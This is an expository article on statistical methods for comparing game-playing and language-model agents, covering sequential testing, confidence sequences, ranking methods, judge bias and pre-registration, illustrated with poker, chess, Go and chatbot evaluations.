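The usual 5 per cent error rate holds only if the analyst looks at the results once, at a time chosen in advance. An analyst who looks more often and stops at the first significant result has more chances to find a false winner. With two equal players and a two-tailed test, looking halfway through and again at the end raises the chance of a false winner from 5 per cent to 8 per cent. Five evenly spaced looks raise it to 14 per cent, and ten raise it to 19 per cent. The t-statistic fluctuates as hands accumulate, and in an endless match it would be certain to cross 1.96 or −1.96 eventually.

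Stopping early can also bias the estimate. Suppose Ann plays a fair game in which she wins or loses 1 on each hand. She stops after one hand if she wins it, and otherwise plays one more. Half the time her average is +1. A quarter of the time she loses and then wins, for an average of 0, and a quarter of the time she loses both, for an average of −1. Her expected average is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = +0.25

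although the game is fair. Her expected total is still zero, because her two-hand losses cost twice as much as her one-hand wins bring in. Dividing by the number of hands creates the bias, since the good runs are short and the bad ones long. A value function fixed years earlier would not prevent this.

Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard to measure how often repeated checking produces false verdicts. They took 71,439 luck-corrected hands that 15 configurations of language-model agents had played against GTO Wizard, and shifted each configuration's scores to average zero. They then drew 5,000 hands from this pool for each of 2,000 simulated agents. A monitor checked an ordinary 95 per cent interval after every hand from the 30th onward, and stopped as soon as the interval excluded zero. It declared a difference for 1,227 of the 2,000, or 61 per cent, though none had a true edge or deficit.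 Half of these false verdicts came within the first 59 hands.

Evaluators are tempted to stop early because hands cost money. Li and colleagues put the price of running a language-model agent through the *PokerSkill* system at $0.07 to $0.30 a hand, so 5,000 hands cost between $350 and $1,500. If an agent is clearly losing after 200 hands, paying for the other 4,800 seems wasteful.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

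A *confidence sequence* lets the analyst look after every hand and stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of hands t. For ordinary 95 per cent intervals, the guarantee is

for each t, P(μ ∈ CI_t) ≥ 0.95

where CI_t is the interval after t hands and μ is the target quantity. For a confidence sequence, it is

P(μ ∈ CI_t for every t ≥ 1) ≥ 0.95

Each ordinary interval has at most a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value, but the misses can happen at different times in different matches, so the chance that at least one interval misses is much higher. With a confidence sequence, there is a 95 per cent chance that every interval in the series contains the true value. The analyst can therefore decide when to stop after seeing the results, because the interval at that time is part of the series.

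The price is a wider interval. Li and colleagues' main version, which they call asymptotic, extends on each side of the average by

w_t = σ̂_t √[ 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × log(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ]

where σ̂_t is the standard deviation of the scores so far, α is the error rate, and ρ is a constant that determines when the interval is tightest compared with an ordinary one. An ordinary 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. At Li and colleagues' default setting, the confidence sequence extends 4.2 standard errors after 100 hands, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.2 after 10,000. Applied to Pluribus's 10,000 hands, it would have given roughly 48 ± 80 mbb/h. An analyst who intends to play a fixed number of hands anyway does better with an ordinary interval. The confidence sequence pays off when the difference may be large enough to settle the match early.

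The value function can keep improving during the match if it follows the past-only rule, but the agents must not change, because the guarantee assumes that the quantity being estimated stays constant. The Claudico match would have failed this condition. Ganzfried recounts that the team removed very large bets from the program's final-round play partway through the match, and later learned from one of the professionals that those bets had been making money.

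### Why the saving is 74-fold or 1.37-fold

Correcting for luck reduced the variance in the 15 agents' matches by a median factor of 54. Li and colleagues found that, under the asymptotic confidence sequence, raw scores needed a median of 74 times as many hands as corrected scores to narrow the interval to one big blind either side of the average. The two factors can differ because stopping depends on how the scores arrive as well as on their overall variance. To narrow the interval to half a big blind either side, the corrected scores needed a median of about 57 hands, while none of the raw series reached that width in the 4,000 to 5,000 hands available.

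The 74-fold saving in the paper's title comes with only an approximate guarantee. The asymptotic version treats averages as if they were normally distributed, which is accurate only after enough hands. In the simulated leaderboard, it found a false difference for 10.4 per cent of the agents, about double the intended 5 per cent, though far below 61 per cent. The most likely cause is no-limit poker's rare, very large pots, which a short series of hands may not contain.

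Li and colleagues also ran an exact version, whose guarantee holds for any number of hands. There the median saving was only 1.37-fold. An exact method has to allow for results that haven't happened yet. Suppose an agent plays well but loses its whole stack of 200 big blinds once in 1,000 hands through some blunder. That costs it 0.2 big blinds a hand, or 200 mbb/h, and a match of 57 hands would probably show no sign of it. The exact method therefore requires the analyst to declare a bound B that no score can exceed, and the half-width of its interval can never be smaller than

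4B log(2/α) / t

With B at 200 big blinds and α at 0.05, a half-width of one big blind requires

t ≥ 4 × 200 × log(40) ≈ 2,951 hands

This formula doesn't include the variance, so the analyst would have to wait for nearly 3,000 hands even if the correction removed all the luck.

The bound of 200 is certain for raw scores, because each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds and can't add more. It is not certain for corrected scores, which also depend on the value function. No recorded corrected score exceeded 154, but that doesn't prove that none could exceed 200. The 1.37-fold saving is therefore what Li and colleagues observed when they applied the formula, but it isn't guaranteed.

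In Leduc hold'em, the corrected scores have a provable bound of 117 chips, compared with 13 for the raw scores. Using that bound, the exact method's interval missed the true value in none of 400 simulated matches, while the asymptotic method's missed it in nine. But the exact method would need more than 17,000 hands to narrow its interval to a tenth of a chip either side, whereas the asymptotic method stopped at a median of 1,789. The two methods will often disagree about whether a match is over, so an analyst who computes both also has to declare in advance which one will decide.

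A reader can use a confidence sequence to check someone else's early stop. Li and colleagues recomputed the interval at the hand where the leaderboard monitor had made each of its 1,227 false claims. The asymptotic interval included zero in all but one case, and the exact interval included it in every case. An interval that includes zero does not show that the agents are equal. When Li and colleagues gave the imaginary agents a true edge of 100 mbb/h, the asymptotic version rarely detected it at the monitor's early stopping point, but did so in 81 per cent of cases when run to 5,000 hands.

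### How Stockfish accepts changes

The developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, face the same problem with every proposed change to its code. Most changes make a tiny difference or none, and measuring a tiny difference takes tens of thousands of games. Volunteers' computers play the changed version against the current one, and the developers use a *sequential probability ratio test* to decide when to stop.

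The test compares two hypotheses about the change, for example that it adds nothing and that it adds 2 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. (An advantage of 2 Elo points means an expected score of 50.3 per cent.) After each result, the test updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of all the results so far under the second hypothesis divided by their probability under the first. If α is the accepted risk of passing a worthless change and β the risk of rejecting a good one, the change passes when

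log(likelihood ratio) ≥ log((1 − β)/α)

and fails when

log(likelihood ratio) ≤ log(β/(1 − α))

With both risks at 5 per cent, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to likelihood ratios of 19 and 1/19. The match continues while the log-likelihood ratio is between these limits.

Checking the likelihood ratio after every game does not invalidate the test. If the change is worthless, the ratio averages 1 at every stage, and the probability that it ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, however long the match goes on. Many confidence sequences rely on the same bound.

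The number of games a sequential test needs depends on how good the change is. Suppose 60 per cent of games are draws and the two hypotheses are 0 and 2 Elo. A match of fixed length with the same two risks would take about 131,000 games. The sequential test takes about 64,000 on average if the change is worth 2 Elo, and about 8,000 if it is worth 10. The slowest case is a change worth 1 Elo, halfway between the hypotheses, which takes about 105,000 games on average and passes half the time. A single sequential test can run longer than the fixed match.

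The developers set the hypotheses and the risks before the first game. A change meant to make the program stronger has to show a gain, whereas one that only simplifies the code has to show that it does no real harm, so its two hypotheses are lower. An analyst could abuse the choice between these one-tailed questions if it were made after the fact, because a change that had failed as an improvement might well pass as a simplification.

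A 5 per cent risk also adds up over many proposals, since one in 20 worthless changes will pass. Stockfish's developers therefore test a change first in fast games and then in slower ones. A worthless change would pass both tests only about once in 400 attempts. A change that passes both probably helps, but the average score when a test stops exaggerates the gain, for the same reason as in Ann's two-hand game. To measure the gain, the developers play separate matches of fixed length against earlier releases.

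## When evaluators disagree because they measure different things

Pluribus's raw result of −70 mbb/h and its luck-corrected result of +48 mbb/h have opposite signs, but both estimate the same quantity, the program's expected winnings against those professionals. If the match had gone on long enough, the two averages would have converged. Evaluators that estimate different quantities can both be right and may still disagree, however much data the analyst collects.

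An analyst can check whether a disagreement is only noise by taking the difference between the two scores in each game, averaging the differences, and dividing the average by its standard error. If both estimators are unbiased for the same quantity, the average difference has an expected value of zero, and its typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of games. If they estimate different quantities μ₁ and μ₂, the average difference approaches μ₁ − μ₂. A large ratio therefore means that the targets differ or that at least one estimator is biased, but a small ratio doesn't show that the targets are the same, because the match may be too short to reveal a difference.

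Fixing the evaluator before the match stops an analyst from picking whichever target favors an agent, but it doesn't make the target the right one. For example, a chess tournament would be a poor way to choose a poker player even if it were announced a year ahead. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments between ten language models in several games. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and eighth at poker, while GPT-5.2 came first at poker and fourth at chess.

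### The mix of opponents

The target can change even within one game. Suppose agent A scores 0.70 on average against opponent X and 0.40 against opponent Y, while agent B scores 0.50 against both. If X makes up a share x of the games, A's expected score is

0.70x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.40 + 0.30x

which is above B's 0.50 exactly when x is more than a third. On a leaderboard where X and Y play equally often, A leads by 0.55 to 0.50. On one where X plays a fifth of the games, B leads by 0.50 to 0.46. With 10,000 games for each agent, both leads would be more than five standard errors from zero. More games would only make the two leaderboards surer of their opposite verdicts.

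An analyst who has separate results against X and Y can recalculate the score for any mix of the two. The same calculation corrects for a match in which the opponents appeared in the wrong proportions. If the target is an equal mix but A played 70 per cent of its games against Y, the plain average over all games estimates 0.49. Averaging the two opponents' results with equal weights estimates the intended 0.55.

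The poker results in *Game Arena* depend heavily on which models took part. Each model played 20,000 hands against each of the other nine, so every opponent counts for a ninth of the total. Grok 4 finished third, winning 27.1 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), although it had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high total to large margins in favourable pairings. It won 90 per cent of its matches against GPT-5 mini, which lost 94.9 bb/100 overall. An evaluator that counted only the pairings won would rank Grok 4 much lower.

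Poker is zero-sum, so the other nine models won everything GPT-5 mini lost. They averaged 10.5 bb/100, and without GPT-5 mini that average would be zero. Grok 4 finished 9.5 bb/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. If Grok 4 won 85 bb/100 more from GPT-5 mini than Opus 4.5 did, removing GPT-5 mini would erase that lead.

Against GTO Wizard AI, these two models ranked in the opposite order. Provost and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 lost 22.3 bb/100 and Grok 4 lost 60, with standard errors of 10.1 and 15.1. The strength of the opponent may explain the reversal, but the prompts and playing conditions also differed. The *Game Arena* models had stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, and could read a record of up to 99 earlier hands that showed both players' cards. In the GTO Wizard matches, each hand was independent. The gap of 37.7 is also only about two standard errors.

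The mix of opponents doesn't always matter this much. *SocialGym* (2026), which evaluates language models in social games, fitted separate ratings against stronger, similar and weaker opponents. A model's rating changed by only 8 Elo points on average, enough to move an expected score from 50 per cent to about 51. The type of game mattered more, as the rankings for bluffing games and for economic games differed from the overall ranking by more than noise could explain.

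### Agents that beat each other in a circle

An Elo rating reduces an agent's strength to one number. If agents i and j have ratings r_i and r_j, the predicted chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Elo ratings cannot describe rock, paper, scissors, because each option would need a higher rating than the one it beats. The best fit gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50 per cent chance for every pairing, even though one option in each pair always beats the other.

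*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes a cycle that earlier researchers had observed among three programs for the board game Go, in which each program usually beat one of the others and lost to the remaining one. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a value network (which judges positions) and the other a policy network (which suggests moves), and the third was Zen. The table gives each program's win rate against the others.

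| Program | Against value version | Against policy version | Against Zen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, value version | – | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| AlphaGo, policy version | 30% | – | 100% | 65% |
| Zen | 60% | 0% | – | 30% |

The policy version has the best average because it always beats Zen. If Zen is left out, it is the weaker of the two AlphaGo versions. Elo ratings fitted to a larger group of eight programs gave it a 59 per cent chance of beating the value version, but the value version won 70 per cent of their games.

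Noise can produce a false circle. When three equally good agents play each other and no pairing ends in a tie, two of the eight possible patterns of winners are circles. Equal agents therefore appear to form a circle a quarter of the time, so an analyst should check that all three results are statistically significant before drawing conclusions from the circle.

When agents beat each other in a circle, adding entrants can also change the ranking. In an artificial example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99 per cent of the time, so all three average 50 per cent. Adding a second copy of C raises B's average to 66 per cent and lowers A's to 34, though neither plays any differently. The extra copy gives B another opponent it nearly always beats and A another it nearly always loses to.

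Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging* to remove this effect. In their game, two players each choose an agent from the pool, and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one player's agent beats the other's. A player may choose at random, using any mix of probabilities over the agents. The method finds a mix that no other mix beats on average, taking the most even one if there are several, and scores every agent against it. In the artificial circle, each agent gets a third of the weight and all three score zero. When the copy of C is added, the two copies split C's third, and every agent still scores zero.

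The Go programs also tie. Since a win rate of 100 per cent has infinite odds, it is easier to use the win rate minus 50 per cent as the payoff. The unbeatable mix is then 62.5 per cent value version, 12.5 per cent policy version and 25 per cent Zen. The policy version's average payoff against it is

0.625 × (−0.20) + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0

and the other two also come to zero. The ordinary average measures how well a program does against the pool as it stands, and it puts the policy version first. Nash averaging measures how well it does against the toughest mix the pool can supply, and it finds no winner.

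### Counting every test or only the hardest

The same choice arises when agents attempt tasks instead of playing each other. Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. One imaginary player chose agents, and the other chose the games on which those agents did worst. The human tied for first with the best programs. The researchers concluded that programs had seemed better than people only because the collection contained too many games that suit programs.

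Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, object that Nash averaging discards most of the evidence. When they applied it to eight programs and 54 Atari games, it put all its weight on four games and produced a four-way tie. When they added a human and an agent that acts at random, all the weight again fell on four games, only one of which was among the original four.

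Lanctot and colleagues suggest treating each game as a voter that ranks the agents. Scores from different games then don't need a common scale, and each game's vote counts equally unless the evaluator decides otherwise. But the evaluator has to choose a voting rule. A program called Rainbow won under all nine rules they tried, while the rank of another program, A3C, depended on the rule.

| Voting rule | Place of A3C |
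|---|---|
| Plurality (counts first places only) | 2nd |
| Single transferable vote | 3rd |
| Approval, Kemeny-Young, ranked pairs, Schulze, iterative maximal lotteries | 4th |
| Borda, Copeland | 5th |

A3C came first in many games and did less well in the others. Plurality counts only first places, whereas Borda gives points for every place. All nine rules used the same scores, so noise does not explain why their results differ.

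An evaluator might want a rule with two properties. An agent that beats each rival on a majority of tasks should come first, and an agent that comes first on two separate sets of tasks should also come first on the combined set. Lanctot and colleagues cite a proof that no rule that always names a definite winner can guarantee both. They favour *maximal lotteries*, a rule that avoids the problem by allowing the winner to be a set of probabilities over agents. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) points out that Nash averaging is a rediscovery of this rule, extended to other kinds of payoff. Both use the same equilibrium calculation, but the payoffs in a maximal lottery are the margins between agents when each task counts as a vote, so no task drops out.

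If a ranking is meant to predict future games, data can help choose between the rules. Lanctot and colleagues repeatedly split 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, ranking the human players on most of the games and testing the ranking on the other 3,000. Elo predicted the order of finish better than Borda but worse than the Copeland rule, which counts pairwise victories. This kind of test can't help choose between evaluators meant for different purposes.

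People who rank chatbots must also decide how to treat repeated questions. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) extended the equilibrium approach to comparisons in which two models answer the same prompt. One imaginary player chooses prompts that separate the models, and two others choose models to compete on them. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, then added copies of prompts on which the top model did badly. By 250 copies, that model had dropped well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500 copies.

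Whether that is an improvement depends on why the prompts repeat. If a rival planted them, it makes sense to ignore the copies. If thousands of people really ask the same question, a company choosing a chatbot for those people should count it thousands of times. For a similar reason, Lanctot and colleagues reject methods that ignore repeated tasks, because an evaluator using them can't mark a task as important.

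The choice of ranking method also affects which models developers build. Liu and colleagues simulated a series of developers, each adding a model designed to top the current ranking. Under Elo, the models specialised in whichever skill the prompts tested most often, and their other skills fell behind. Under the equilibrium ranking, later models improved across all the skills.

### One strong opponent or the worst possible one

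Provost and colleagues score poker agents by their results against a single opponent. GTO Wizard AI approximates a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that, in a two-player game with alternating seats, loses to nobody on average. It doesn't adjust to the player it faces. An agent's *exploitability* is a different target quantity, the amount it would lose to an opponent who knew its strategy and chose the best possible reply:

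exploitability(σ) = max over τ of u(τ, σ)

where u(τ, σ) is what an opponent with strategy τ wins on average from an agent with strategy σ. Since GTO Wizard AI is one of the possible opponents, an agent's expected loss to it can't be larger than the agent's exploitability. The benchmark therefore puts a floor under exploitability but no ceiling over it.

Provost and colleagues use rock, paper, scissors to show how much the two can differ. A player who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who chooses at random, as a perfect player would, but loses every round to an opponent who has noticed the pattern. In poker, the benchmark detects actions that lose money against a perfect opponent, but it misses sound actions that the agent takes too often or too rarely.

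They expect language models to make many mistakes of the second sort. For example, GPT-5.3 re-raises an opening raise only with its very best hands and calls with almost everything else. An observant opponent could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 re-raised. GTO Wizard AI doesn't model its opponents, so it never exploits this pattern.

The difference is clearest for the simplest agent in the benchmark, a program that folds every hand. It loses 64.6 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, about level with GPT-4o at −64.9, though GPT-4o's standard error of 15 means the two could still differ considerably. The folding program can lose only its forced bets, which average 0.75 big blinds a hand, so its exploitability is exactly 75 bb/100, which an opponent can win by raising every time. GTO Wizard AI wins about 10 less, presumably because it sometimes folds a weak hand first. Folding about 14 per cent of its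 hands from the small blind would account for the gap. Li (2026), a student thesis on poker strategy, describes this trade-off, in which equilibrium play is safe in the worst case but may not win the most from a weak opponent.

GPT-4o has no such limit on its losses, since it can put up to 200 big blinds into a pot. Its exploitability could be far above 75 bb/100, but the benchmark doesn't estimate it. To predict how a model would fare against professionals who study its play, a researcher needs an estimate of exploitability more than the win rate.

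These results cover models from early 2026 and before, and stronger ones have since been released. By May 2026, *PokerSkill* had reported that GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 with an ordinary prompt, compared with 16 for the best model in the original benchmark. Its loss fell to 5.7 when the prompt included relevant advice from a library written by expert players. The first figure measures the model alone, and the second measures the model combined with expert advice. Two models could in principle rank differently with and without the library. Claude Opus 4.7 lost less than Opus 4.6 with the ordinary prompt and slightly more with the library, but both gaps were smaller than their standard errors.

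### Chess engines as judges

So far, each evaluator has started from real results. When there are too few results, an analyst can use a program to judge the play instead. For example, chess champions of different eras never played each other, but a chess engine can estimate how much worse each of their moves was than the best one available. This loss is usually measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and the player with the lowest average loss ranks highest.

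An engine used in this way looks much like a value function in AIVAT, but the mathematics is different. In AIVAT, errors in the values cancel on average, because the analyst uses the values only to correct the real result. When an engine's opinion replaces the result, nothing cancels its errors. If b is the judge's average error, σ the standard deviation of its verdicts and n their number, the expected squared error of the average is

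b² + σ²/n

More data reduces only the second term. If a judge is wrong by 3 percentage points on average and its verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the two terms are equal after about 280 verdicts. Beyond that number, most of the expected squared error comes from bias, which the standard error does not measure.

Even a perfect engine can mislead, because players choose the kind of positions they get into. Imagine that Paul loses 5 centipawns a move in quiet positions and 30 in sharp ones, while Quinn loses 4 and 25. Quinn is more accurate in both. But if Paul keeps four fifths of his positions quiet and Quinn only half, the averages are

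Paul: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10
Quinn: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 25 = 14.5

and the ranking favours Paul. This is the problem of opponent mix again, with positions in place of opponents. There is also a question of what the analyst wants to know. A player who sets a trap may make a move that the engine marks down and that wins more games against people, who often fall into it. Accuracy and expected score are separate target quantities.

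Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish to find out where language models lose their games, but ranked the models by game results. Stockfish's estimates agreed with the ratings, showing the models roughly level in the opening and the stronger ones pulling ahead later. The two evaluators could have disagreed, because a model lost the game if it failed four times in a row to produce a legal move, however good its position.

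### Language models as judges

Many tasks, such as answering open questions, have no final score, so researchers often ask a language model which of two answers is better. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose games partly to avoid relying on such judgements, noting that human and model judges both apply inconsistent standards and can favour answers that are long or that flatter the reader.

A model may also favour its own answers, a bias known as *self-preference*. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge for all their comparisons, and it came first in their equilibrium ranking. With only one judge, we can't tell from the data whether its answers were better or it favoured them because they were its own. Liu and colleagues warn readers not to treat the ranking as an objective assessment. Self-preference is less of a problem for their main finding, because that concerns how the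 ranking changes when someone adds prompts but keeps the same judge.

In a close comparison, a slight bias is enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose people prefer model M's answer to model N's 48 per cent of the time, and the judge agrees with them except that it wrongly awards M one in 20 of the comparisons it should lose. The judge's figure for M is

0.48 + 0.05 × 0.52 = 0.506

With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.0016, so M would appear to be the better model with a t-statistic of nearly 4. Running several judges can show that the verdict depends on the judge, but not which judge is right. If the judges all favor long answers, they will agree on a wrong verdict.

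### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* makes a biased judge useful by having people check a random sample of its verdicts. Suppose the target quantity is the share of comparisons in which people prefer M. A model judges 10,000 comparisons and chooses M in 56 per cent of them. Both people and the model judge another 400, chosen at random from the same source. In those 400, people choose M 50 per cent of the time and the model does so 57 per cent of the time. The estimate is

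people's average on the 400 + (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 400)

= 0.50 + (0.56 − 0.57) = 0.49

The part in brackets is a correction. Both samples come from the same source, so the judge's average should be the same in each, apart from chance. The correction therefore averages zero however biased the judge is, for the same reason that Ann's corrections averaged zero with absurd values. Here the judge chose M slightly more often than usual in the 400, which suggests that the sample happened to favor M, so the analyst subtracts a point from M's score.

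This is a control variate with one difference. In poker the deck gives the exact average of the control, while here the analyst has to estimate it from the 10,000 comparisons, which adds a little noise. If Y is a person's verdict and f the judge's, each recorded as 1 for M and 0 for N, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N

where n is 400 and N is 10,000. If the judge agrees with people 80 per cent of the time, the standard error is about 0.023, compared with 0.025 for the human verdicts alone. That makes the 400 human verdicts worth about 490. The gain is modest because a judge that is wrong one time in five doesn't track human opinion very closely. If it agreed less than about 76 per cent of the time, the correction would add more noise than it removed.

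The analyst can do better by multiplying the correction by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge counts for less. With the best λ, the variance is the human sample's variance multiplied by

1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In this example ρ is about 0.6, and the 400 verdicts are worth about 610. Even an infinite supply of free machine verdicts would raise that only to 625, so better agreement with people is worth more than further judging.

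The guarantee depends on choices that the analyst must make without looking at the human verdicts. The most important concerns the judge itself, including the version of the model, its instructions and its scoring rule. Suppose a developer rewrites the instructions until the judge matches all 400 human verdicts, perhaps by including them as examples. The judge now chooses M in 50 per cent of the 400. If it still chooses M in 56 per cent of the other 10,000, the estimate becomes

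0.50 + (0.56 − 0.50) = 0.56

and the judge's bias has returned in full. The developer can avoid this by adjusting the instructions on separate human verdicts, or by cross-fitting, so that no verdict corrects a judge it helped to shape. Estimating λ from the 400 does little harm, since it is a single number fitted to reduce the variance.

The 400 comparisons must also be a random sample. If people check only the answers they find interesting, or skip the long ones, the judge's average on those answers will differ from its average on the rest for reasons other than chance, and the correction will no longer average zero. The sample size must be set in advance, because an analyst who keeps collecting human verdicts until M is ahead biases the result, as does one who stops a poker match at a favourable moment. If an analyst tries 20 judges against the same 400 verdicts and reports the one that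 most favours M, that choice biases the result even though each of the 20 estimates is valid.

Even when the analyst does all this properly, the estimate is unbiased only for what the people in the sample prefer. If they prefer confident answers to correct ones, the method will reproduce that preference accurately. An analyst who wants to measure correctness needs people who can check the answers, and has to ask them whether the answers are correct.

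## Pre-registering a comparison of agents

If an analyst chooses the value function, the test or the judge after seeing the results, a reader of the paper usually can't tell. *Pre-registration* is a public, dated commitment to the hypotheses, the evaluator and the analysis. Researchers make it before collecting the data, usually on a website that adds a time stamp. Medical researchers have long done this. ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, now has over half a million entries, as Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*.

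### The argument and its premises

The argument for pre-registering a comparison of agents goes as follows:

1. An error rate belongs to a procedure, not to a single result.
2. A choice that the analyst makes after seeing the results becomes part of the procedure and changes its error rate.
3. Readers can't see when the analyst made the choice.
4. Readers therefore need a dated commitment to know the error rate.

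An error rate is, almost by definition, a property of the analyst's procedure for reaching verdicts. The verdict from a single match is either right or wrong. The 5 per cent in a significance test is how often that procedure would declare a false winner over many matches between equal players.

A choice made after the match changes the error rate only if different results would have led to a different choice. An analyst who picks a value function after the match, but would have picked the same one whatever cards came, leaves the error rate unchanged. The size of the effect also varies widely. Choosing the direction of a one-tailed test after the match raises the error rate from 5 per cent to 10, while tuning ten weights to the t-statistic raises it to 97.

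Readers can sometimes work out when a value function was chosen without a registered plan. DeepStack's value function, for example, clearly predated its match, and a very large average correction can reveal that a value function was tuned. Readers therefore need some dated evidence they can check, which need not be a registered plan, though for most researchers a plan is the easiest way to provide it.

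Even with a plan, readers can't tell whether the analyst played other matches and left them out, and the test's assumptions may still be false.

### Whether the analyst's intentions matter

Statisticians who accept the *likelihood principle* hold that the evidence in a set of results depends only on how probable those results are under each hypothesis. They therefore don't think error rates measure evidence, and they consider the analyst's intentions irrelevant to it.

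Suppose agent A wins 9 games out of 12 against agent B. If the analyst had planned to play 12 games, the chance of equal agents producing a result at least this good for A is 0.073, which is not significant at 5 per cent. If the analyst had planned to play until B won three games, the chance is 0.033, which is significant. Yet the games are the same. If A wins each game with probability p, the probability of this record is proportional to

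p⁹(1 − p)³

under either plan. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior opinion about p and updates it on the results, would draw the same conclusion in both cases.

This is a serious objection to making the verdict depend on a stopping rule, but it is weaker against other late choices because it assumes that readers have all the results and know where they came from. If the analyst played 20 matches and reported only the best, a Bayesian has to allow for that selection, which requires knowing about it.

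A value function isn't part of the results, so a Bayesian with the full record of Pluribus's hands could ignore every corrected score and work from the cards and bets. But most readers see only a summary. Anyone who treated Kim and Sandholm's tuned result of 2,062 mbb/h, with its standard error of 25, as an ordinary noisy measurement would be badly misled, whatever their prior.

*A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, makes a similar argument. It accepts that "Bayesian robots" with fully reported data might not need pre-registration, but defends it for everyone else as a practical tool against bias. It adds that even astrophysicists need a firewall between the analyst and the data.

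### Theory and severe tests

The paper that the blog was answering appeared in 2020 as *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, by Szollosi and colleagues. They reject the claim that pre-registration solves statistical problems, such as the high error rate that comes from running many tests, and the milder claim that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. They argue that a test's value depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that a plan can't improve a poor match. Lakens (2025) quotes their view that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary" in lecture slides on the criticisms of pre-registration.

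In poker, the model matches the theory about as closely as it could, because the rules define the target quantity and the deck gives the exact probabilities. But the corrected score is unbiased for any value function the analyst fixes in advance, so the theory doesn't determine which one to use, and Kim and Sandholm exploited that choice.

The objection is stronger when the question is vague. If researchers want to know whether a language model "reasons strategically" and pre-register a quiz on poker terms, the score will be honest but won't measure strategic reasoning.

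The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test helps answer both objections. A test is severe if a false claim would very probably fail it. Kim and Sandholm's tuned evaluators produced a win for all 14 players, and could have done so for a player who folded every hand, so a win under one of them is no evidence of skill. The psychologist Daniël Lakens uses this idea to defend pre-registration, arguing that a plan lets other people judge how severe a test was, though it doesn't make the test more severe. Readers of an agent comparison need such a plan because a value function fixed in advance and one tuned to the results can produce the same number.

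### The record in psychology

Psychologists took up pre-registration after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a 2015 project in which the Open Science Collaboration repeated a large set of studies. Of the original studies, 97 per cent had reported significant results, compared with only 36 per cent of the repeats, whose effects were about half as large.

She also cites *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), in which Scheel, Schijen and Lakens examined registered reports. In this format, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 per cent of 152 ordinary papers but in only 44 per cent of 71 registered reports.

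That gap is too large to be chance, but the plan may not explain all of it. A journal can't reject a registered report because the result is negative, and researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Pre-registration without a promise of publication has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared pre-registered psychology studies with similar ones without a plan and found no clear drop in positive results, although the pre-registered studies tended to have larger samples.

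Plans also do little good if researchers write them late or nobody reads them. Collins, in *the preregistration halo*, cites a 2020 study of economics in which over 90 per cent of randomised trials were unregistered. Only half of the rest were registered before the intervention began, and most of the plans lacked detail.

Collins also discusses a 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues, who reported that new findings replicated well when laboratories used practices such as pre-registration. The journal retracted it the following year, partly because the researchers had not pre-registered the analysis behind their main claim, although they wrote that they had. A time-stamped plan helps only if someone compares it with the paper.

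### Vaccaro's template for AI agents

Vaccaro's paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, concerns experiments in which language models play economic games, negotiate or answer psychologists' questions. These experiments with AI agents are cheap to run and leave researchers many choices. Experiments on people leave many choices too, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try them all, while ordinary machine-learning benchmarks are cheap but have fixed questions and scoring, which leave less to choose. In a simulation with 2,430 versions of one such agent experiment, Vaccaro found that the choice of version could reverse the conclusion.

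She proposes a template that researchers fill in before collecting data. Its main parts are these:

| Part of the plan | What researchers write down |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact version of each model, and the date of access if they reach it through a company's servers |
| Settings | Randomness settings, random seeds, limits on length and time, and the number of retries |
| Prompts | The full text word for word, including examples and any documents the agent can look up |
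| Outcome and test | The main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for a conclusion |
| Judge | The judging model's version and prompt, and what happens if judges disagree or refuse |
| Exclusions | How to treat refusals and answers that the scoring program can't read |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Later decisions | Rules for changing the design in response to early results |

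A company can change the model behind a product name, so the name alone doesn't identify the model. A pre-registration also has to give prompts word for word, because small changes in wording or layout can change an agent's behaviour. Vaccaro also lists choices that are easy to overlook, such as the agent's memory, the tools it can use and the way the researchers group requests. A plan for comparing two agents should fix all of these for both agents, or one may do better only because it had more time or better tools.

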